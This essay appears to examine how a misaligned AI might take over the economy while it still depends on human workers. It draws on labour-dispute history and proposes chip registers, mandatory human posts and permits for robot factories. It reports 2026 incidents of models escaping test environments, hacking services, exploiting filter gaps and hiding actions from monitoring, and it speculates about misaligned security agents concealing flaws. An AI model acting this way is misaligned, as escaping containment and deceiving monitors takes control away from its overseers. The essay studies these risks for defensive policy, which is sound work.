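Computers replaced many of the workers, but other people replaced some of them. Leighton said that the presses at Wapping were second-hand and 16 years old, much like the ones the printers already used. The company mainly needed other people who could run them. A misaligned AI that could coach new workers might likewise overcome a strike long before it had enough robots to do the work.

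News International had also prepared for the printers' allies. It moved its papers by road, which made the rail unions' promised support useless. Leighton told Parliament that Murdoch had set up six separate companies in the year before the strike. British law restricted strikes and boycotts against businesses other than the workers' own employer, so action against one of these companies could be unlawful even though Murdoch controlled them all.

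The company's managers had legal advice that they could avoid redundancy pay by dismissing everyone who took part in the strike. Leighton read out a lawyers' letter, written a month before the walkout, about "the cheapest way" to get rid of the workforce, and estimated that the company had saved at least £40 million. David Trippier, a junior employment minister, replied that the government's laws had corrected a balance of power that favoured the unions, and that strikers had to be reminded they were risking their jobs.

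The printers held out for just over a year. They received compensation but did not get their jobs back. The company stopped recognising their unions and, according to the Marx Memorial Library's *Wapping Dispute*, has never resumed. Most other national newspaper publishers soon followed, moving to new plants and cutting thousands of jobs.

### Could the printers have won?

Blissett thinks the unions could have won the dispute, though several other historians think technology and hostile laws had made it unwinnable. In September 1985 Murdoch's Wapping plant wasn't ready, and he was short of money after buying Twentieth Century Fox. Managers later told Blissett that a strike then would have led them to offer some printers jobs at Wapping and keep recognising the unions. Many jobs would still have gone, but probably through negotiated redundancies, as at Murdoch's Australian papers.

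The printers may have had another chance after the strike began. Their largest union, SOGAT, asked its members at newspaper wholesalers not to handle Murdoch's papers. Members in Liverpool, Glasgow and London refused to handle them, but many branches elsewhere did little. Managers told Blissett that a nationwide boycott would have forced a settlement before the courts could stop it. Instead, the High Court ruled the boycott unlawful, fined the union £25,000 and seized its assets. SOGAT called the boycott off in May.

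Blissett is a former union official and relies heavily on what people remembered years later, so this account may overstate how close the printers came. It's also easier for managers to say what they would have conceded once nobody can ask them for it. But the timing is persuasive, because the company stopped needing the printers between September and January, and almost all of their unity came after that change.

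### Warning, unity and the state

Early warning helped only when people believed it. The West Coast dockworkers worked alongside the new machines and could hardly doubt the threat, while the printers had to rely on reports from colleagues they didn't respect. The printers should also have given very little weight to the Wapping managers' assurances, since Fearon's argument about promises that are easy to make applies to employers too. A misaligned AI's factories might be as visible as the Wapping plant and have an equally innocent stated purpose. Electricians and maintenance staff would probably be the first to notice something wrong, and the people with the power to act might not listen to them.

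Replacing the dockworkers secretly would have been much harder, because a shipping company can't build a second Los Angeles harbour unnoticed, the way a newspaper company can move its printing two miles away. By the same reasoning, grid workers may be in a safer position than people who assemble robots, because an AI could build another robot factory under another company's name but would struggle to build a second national grid.

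Governments mattered in every case, but they did not always help the workers. In 2024 Biden let the strike go ahead. In 1986 the police closed roads around Wapping so that delivery lorries could leave on time. According to his *Industrial policy*, the minister Norman Tebbit had earlier told Margaret Thatcher that he favoured giving employers more freedom to dismiss strikers. An AI supply chain crosses many countries, so some of its workers would probably face a government that wanted the AI to succeed.

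These cases can't show which factor mattered most. The East Coast dockworkers had good information, strong unity and sympathetic politicians all at once. The printers were divided and deceived, and they faced a hostile government. A group with excellent warning but no political support might do much worse than the dockworkers, but none of the three cases had that combination.

### What an AI could do that these employers couldn't

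The employers in all three cases were bound by laws they hadn't written alone, and workers could appeal to an authority above their employer, as the Tlaxcalans appealed to the Spanish crown. When dockworkers and employers disagree about the contract, they can go to an arbitrator whom neither side controls. Even Murdoch, who won almost completely, had to win in court. An AI that had taken control might itself be the highest authority, and then no outside party could solve the commitment problem.

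The employers also never stopped needing people entirely. Containers eliminated much of the dock work, but the remaining dockworkers could still close a port in 2024, which gave employers a reason to keep old promises such as the container royalties. None of these cases shows a stronger side keeping a promise to people after it no longer needed any.

Pensions come closest to a bargain that lasts after workers lose their leverage. A dockworker who retired under the 1960 agreement could no longer threaten to strike, but the union and the employers ran the pension fund together, an arbitrator could settle disputes about it, and younger dockworkers could still strike. So people without leverage can keep benefiting from a bargain if someone else can enforce it. After a takeover, the enforcer would have to be another AI or people who still controlled something the misaligned AI needed.

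The printers also had less to lose than an AI's helpers might. They lost their wages, and many lost their trade, but they could look for other work and claim state benefits. Their employer wanted to sell newspapers to people like them and had no reason to want them dead. If a misaligned AI controlled the whole economy, there might be no other employer and no state to pay benefits.

Robots could also replace workers faster than containers did. Dockworkers have had more than sixty years to adapt to containers, with a new contract every few years. If the number of robots doubled every year, an AI could go from a million robots to the 30 million it might need within one six-year contract like the ILA's. Workers who planned to ask for more in the next contract might not get to negotiate one.

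The analogy works much better before any takeover. A misaligned AI hiding inside an ordinary company would still have to obey contracts and court orders, or risk drawing attention to itself. For example, until October 2030 it couldn't openly run a fully automated container terminal under the East Coast contract, however good its robots were. The dockworkers won that limit to protect their jobs, but it would slow the AI even if they never suspected that an AI was running the company.

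## Policy proposals and recent pauses: using or prolonging the dependence

The East Coast dock contract restricts what machines may do at a container terminal, whoever runs it. Governments could write similar rules for the AI supply chain while people still operate all of it. They could do this without first catching a misaligned AI, which matters because in most of the scenarios people find out too late. But the rules would cost ordinary companies money, and voters and officials would have to accept that cost before they could see the danger.

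### Regulating chips before trouble starts

Shulman thinks the long supply chains behind AI would make a hostile AI only a little easier to disrupt once trouble had begun. He told Patel that they matter mainly because they give governments a chance to regulate AI worldwide beforehand.

Chips are the obvious place to start because they depend on very few suppliers, whereas a buyer can usually find another copper mine. Every EUV scanner comes from one Dutch town, and TSMC dominates advanced chip making. A few governments could therefore make sellers record where each scanner and each large batch of chips went, and could send inspectors to the data centres that received the chips. They could then enforce rules such as Shulman's example, which would stop companies from going far beyond the size of earlier training runs until government inspectors had checked their safety measures.

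A large AI would be hard to hide from such inspectors. Shulman imagines a model that takes up 80 terabytes. The leading chips at the time of the interview had 80 or 160 gigabytes of fast memory, so running one copy would take 500 to 1,000 of them. But storing a stolen copy is easy because hard disks are cheap. An AI could also probably squeeze many of its abilities into a much smaller model. Chip rules would therefore protect people best early on. They also wouldn't stop the chips already in data centres, most of which could run for years.

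Keeping a register of chips should cost little compared with the chips themselves. Deciding what the inspectors should demand is harder. Shulman thinks a government could easily get this wrong, because scientists disagree about the risk and an official who cares mostly about outpacing rival countries may prefer to listen to those who see no danger. He also thinks the United States and its allies could agree on common rules but make them too weak, for fear of being overtaken.

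### Keeping people in essential posts

American rules have long required a licensed operator at the controls of a running nuclear reactor. A government could likewise require humans to do certain jobs in power stations, chip factories and robot factories.

A job that the law requires a human to hold gives that person leverage only if something stops when they leave. Someone overseeing a factory that can run without them has no leverage. The law would therefore have to cover the equipment too. For example, it could require a main power switch that only a person standing next to it can turn on, with no network connection for an AI to hack.

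Such posts in power stations could keep even a very capable AI dependent on people, though Cotra notes that it might find a creative way around this.

The cost depends on how many people the law requires. One person per factory would be cheap, but an AI would have only a few people to bribe or threaten. Requiring more people as the robot fleet grew would make the law much harder to evade, but also much more expensive. Suppose the law required one person on duty at all times for every ten robots, the ratio AGIBOT hopes to reach at its theme park. Filling each post for all 168 hours of the week would take 4.2 full-time workers. At $40,000 a year each, they would cost $168,000, or almost $17,000 per robot. If robots ever cost the $0.40 an hour that Todd considers possible, each robot would cost only about $3,500 a year. Its owner would have a strong reason to campaign against the law or move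 to a country without it.

### Permits for factories that make more factories

Governments could instead limit machines that can reproduce without people, but such machines are hard to define. Forethought expects robot factories to reproduce only as a group, so a rule requiring a permit for any factory that can reproduce itself might cover none of them. A workable rule would have to apply to the whole network, perhaps by capping the number of new robots each year or by reserving production of one essential part, such as the reducers, for factories that people run.

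A cap on robot growth could give people much more time. Going from one million robots to 30 million takes about five years if the fleet doubles every year, but would take almost 19 years if permits held growth to 20% a year.

Cheating would quickly undo this. If an AI hid 100,000 of the million robots and doubled their number every year, it would have 30 million hidden robots after a little over eight years. Their factories could pass for ordinary businesses at first but would become very hard to miss as the fleet grew into the millions. So inspectors might have a few years to find them, if they could visit factories in every country with a robot industry. Most humanoid robots come from China, so American permits alone would limit very little.

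Some bills now before lawmakers would help build up the body of inspectors that such rules need. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, supports four California bills on independent safety assessments, standards for AI auditors, protections for young people and biological threats. According to OpenAI's summaries, none covers robot factories or jobs that humans must hold.

### Looking for steps towards self-sufficiency

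Cotra suggests a less demanding measure, watching for signs that an AI is trying to become self-sufficient. She reasons that an AI attempting a takeover would be trying to depend less on people.

One sign that AI is becoming less dependent on people might be robot makers using a growing share of their robots to build other robots, which Forethought expects to be one of the first jobs for autonomous robots. Another might be AI companies buying their suppliers, which Cotra expects if those suppliers automate too slowly. A third might be someone stockpiling far more spare parts than usual. Power companies and chip factories could also hold drills in which some staff stay at home and the rest record what fails. This would replace today's guesses about failure times with measurements, though a misaligned AI could learn from the measurements too.

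Ordinary companies also do most of these things for profit. Suppose one robot company in a thousand secretly serves a misaligned AI, and all of those companies stockpile parts, as do one in ten ordinary companies. Out of 1,000 companies, about 101 would have stockpiles, and only one of those would be working for the AI. Inspectors would need several independent signs before they could justify shutting anything down.

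They would also need signs that an AI couldn't fake. METR and Redwood Research reviewed OpenAI's internal systems in 2026 and found a flaw that AI agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI told them it had fixed all the flaws affecting its safeguards, but they hadn't verified this. An AI that controlled the monitoring software could falsify robot production figures, but it would have more trouble deceiving a person who counted the robots at the factory.

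Cotra warns against waiting for an obviously self-sufficient AI before putting safeguards in place, because an AI might take control while it still needed people.

### OpenAI's two pauses in 2026

OpenAI, a leading developer, has already withheld something from its AIs twice. Fortune (2026) reports that in July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked five services, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI also had early evidence that Astra, a model it was about to release, might have hacking abilities that OpenAI's rules class as critical.

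On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks. In this training, a model practises tasks and whatever earns a high score is strengthened. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the pause covered the company's latest models intended for release, while smaller training runs and tests continued. The largest planned run stayed on hold until the company had more evidence that its models would behave as intended, and many other jobs had to wait until engineers moved them to more secure systems. OpenAI reported "great cost and delays" to its research. The new monitoring also needs about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors, a continuing expense that a less careful rival could avoid.

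The next pause followed an escape on 20 September. A model in training was supposed to search a stored copy of the web, but it found a gap in the filtering of internet addresses and reached a public chatbot, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) adds that an alarm went off within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours before someone stopped it by hand. The manual stop is some support for keeping people in such posts, although a hostile AI could do a lot in that time.

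OpenAI then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any internal use of them with tools. ChatGPT and the service OpenAI sells to other developers kept running, as 北京商报 reports in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026). Before restarting, the company required itself to confirm that the gap was closed and to attack its own systems to look for other gaps.

OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the escape, with no internet access. It did not resume the run that had escaped, and planned a new one with more work on alignment. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argued that developers should have to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. By November OpenAI could stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表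 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

A company can therefore still stop training its best AIs and decide for itself when to start again. But OpenAI withheld very little that an AI would need to survive. The chips stayed on, customers kept using the products, and neither pause required anything of chip factories or power companies. Together the two pauses lasted less than a month, while by the growth models' estimates, replacing human workers could take from two and a half to fifteen years.

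During the September pause, OpenAI also needed AIs to help it contain AIs. Teams of agents tried to break out of their restricted environments, and Reuters reports that they found previously unknown flaws, which the company fixed. OpenAI expects models to do most of its security work soon. If those models were misaligned, they could report minor flaws and hide the ones they could use. Both pauses also followed an escape that people had noticed, whereas in Shulman's hidden branch nothing would happen to make a company stop.

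### Stopping alone and stopping together

A pause by one company doesn't tell us whether rivals could jointly refuse an AI something for years while each lost money by refusing. The record of 2026 is not very encouraging. In June, Anthropic called for a global pause in AI development, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). But when OpenAI paused in August, Anthropic held that its most capable models needed no pause if developers followed the safeguards in its 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Anthropic did freeze some of its training environments and pause non-essential training after its own models escaped from tests, 北京商报 reports. So both companies held something back during 2026, but each was reacting to its own incidents.

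By late September the heads of both companies were calling for a slowdown. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that President Trump had just agreed with Chinese President Xi Jinping to share information on AI dangers. Trump then told reporters that the United States was leading China by a lot and would not be "putting on brakes".

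The companies may also need a government's permission to stop together, because competition law restricts agreements between rivals. According to TechSpot, their calls to slow down had already helped prompt an antitrust lawsuit.

OpenAI has since proposed that developers agree on a series of capability thresholds and prove that their safeguards are adequate before crossing each one (*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI*, 2026). It argues that a company holding back alone can lose ground, and that its own pause hurt its competitive position. OpenAI wants the first check to test how well people can monitor a model, but hasn't decided where to set the threshold or how a company would pass.

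Even if this worked, a joint refusal to supply an AI with chips, power and robots would be much harder. Only a few companies train the most capable models, while a supply boycott would need thousands of companies in many countries, most of which sell to customers who have nothing to do with AI.

### People may give the work away

Even if people could keep their place in the supply chain, they may not try. *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that people could lose their influence without any AI plotting against them, because companies and states gain by replacing people with AI.

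The argument is that economies and governments serve people fairly well today largely because they need people to take part. In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to labour, and consumer spending is about 70% of the economy. If AIs did the work, workers would receive a smaller share of income and could buy less. A government funded by taxes on AI profits would have little reason to do what its citizens wanted.

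Competition makes it hard for companies to resist replacing people with AI. A company that insists on human oversight of every decision may lose to one that doesn't. Companies can run as many copies of an AI as their chips allow, but a human expert takes years to train. Employers also have to pay payroll taxes and follow safety rules for people, but have few such obligations for AIs. The companies that gain most can spend some of their new wealth on influencing politicians, including those who would have to defend a law requiring humans in certain posts.

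People and companies would also stop investing in skills they expected AI to take over. If young people stopped training as grid technicians, for example, the existing technicians would be harder to replace and would have strong bargaining power for a few years. After they retired, the law might still require human operators, but few people would know how to do the work.

All this could happen while people were getting richer. *Gradual Disempowerment* describes a version in which people live well on income from shares or state payments while their part in economic decisions shrinks towards nothing. A misaligned AI in such a world could wait until it no longer needed human workers.

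Shulman had given Patel a more hopeful picture two years earlier. He said that many people today couldn't defend themselves in a fight, but they are safe because institutions protect them and the people running those institutions want them protected. Similarly, someone with no economically useful skills could have an AI lawyer, financial adviser and political adviser that wanted to help. Patel worried that people would end up like an endangered species. Shulman replied that nobody tries to give wild animals what they want, whereas a loyal AI would try to do that for people.

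*Gradual Disempowerment* argues that making each AI follow its designers' intentions would not be enough, because competition could still push whole economies and states away from what people want. It offers some proposals for slowing the process but concludes that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it. The disagreement with Shulman seems to be about whether people with loyal advisers would act on good advice when it was expensive. Such people would at least see the problem coming, which *Gradual Disempowerment* does not assume. But Shulman's answer depends on the advisers being loyal. A misaligned adviser would recommend automating the power stations and could support this with accurate cost figures.

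Physical work may also slow the process. *Gradual Disempowerment* is mostly about AIs that take over mental work, and Forethought expects physical jobs to go later. Electricians and miners might therefore keep some bargaining power for years after office workers lose theirs. Forethought also allows that people might choose not to fully automate physical work, though it expects the incentives to automate it to be huge.

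### The price of waiting

Those incentives include benefits almost everyone wants. Forethought thinks cheap robot labour could relieve hunger and disease and give everybody the material comfort only the richest people have now. Any rule that prolonged AI's dependence on human workers would delay some of these benefits.

About 60 million people die each year. If AI and robots could prevent a tenth of those deaths, delaying them by a year would lead to 6 million more deaths. Redwood Research expects a takeover to kill about half of everyone alive, or roughly 4 billion people. A year's delay would then save more lives than it lost if it cut the chance of a takeover by more than 0.15 percentage points, for example from 20% to 19.8%. This rough estimate counts only people alive today and leaves out every benefit except longer lives, but changing the inputs severalfold would still leave the threshold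 at around one percentage point or less.

A limit on robot factories would probably delay new medicines less than a long pause in AI training would, because AIs could go on designing drugs. It would still delay some of them. Forethought notes that parts of science may not speed up until there is much more physical equipment for experiments.

The more serious worry is that a delay might not reduce the risk at all, because rivals might not wait. If one country stopped adding robots for two years while another doubled its fleet every year, the second would end up with four times as many robots as it started with. If its fleet doubled every six months, it would have 16 times as many. Forethought thinks a country that led in AI and robotics could quickly gain a decisive economic and military advantage. A government that waited alone would therefore be taking a risk, and it might leave the most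 careless country in the lead.

Shulman argues that the major powers should give each other credible assurances, since none of them wants an AI to overthrow its government. Chip registers and factory inspections would help make those assurances credible even if they never caught a misaligned AI, because a government is unlikely to wait for long unless it can check that its rivals are waiting too.
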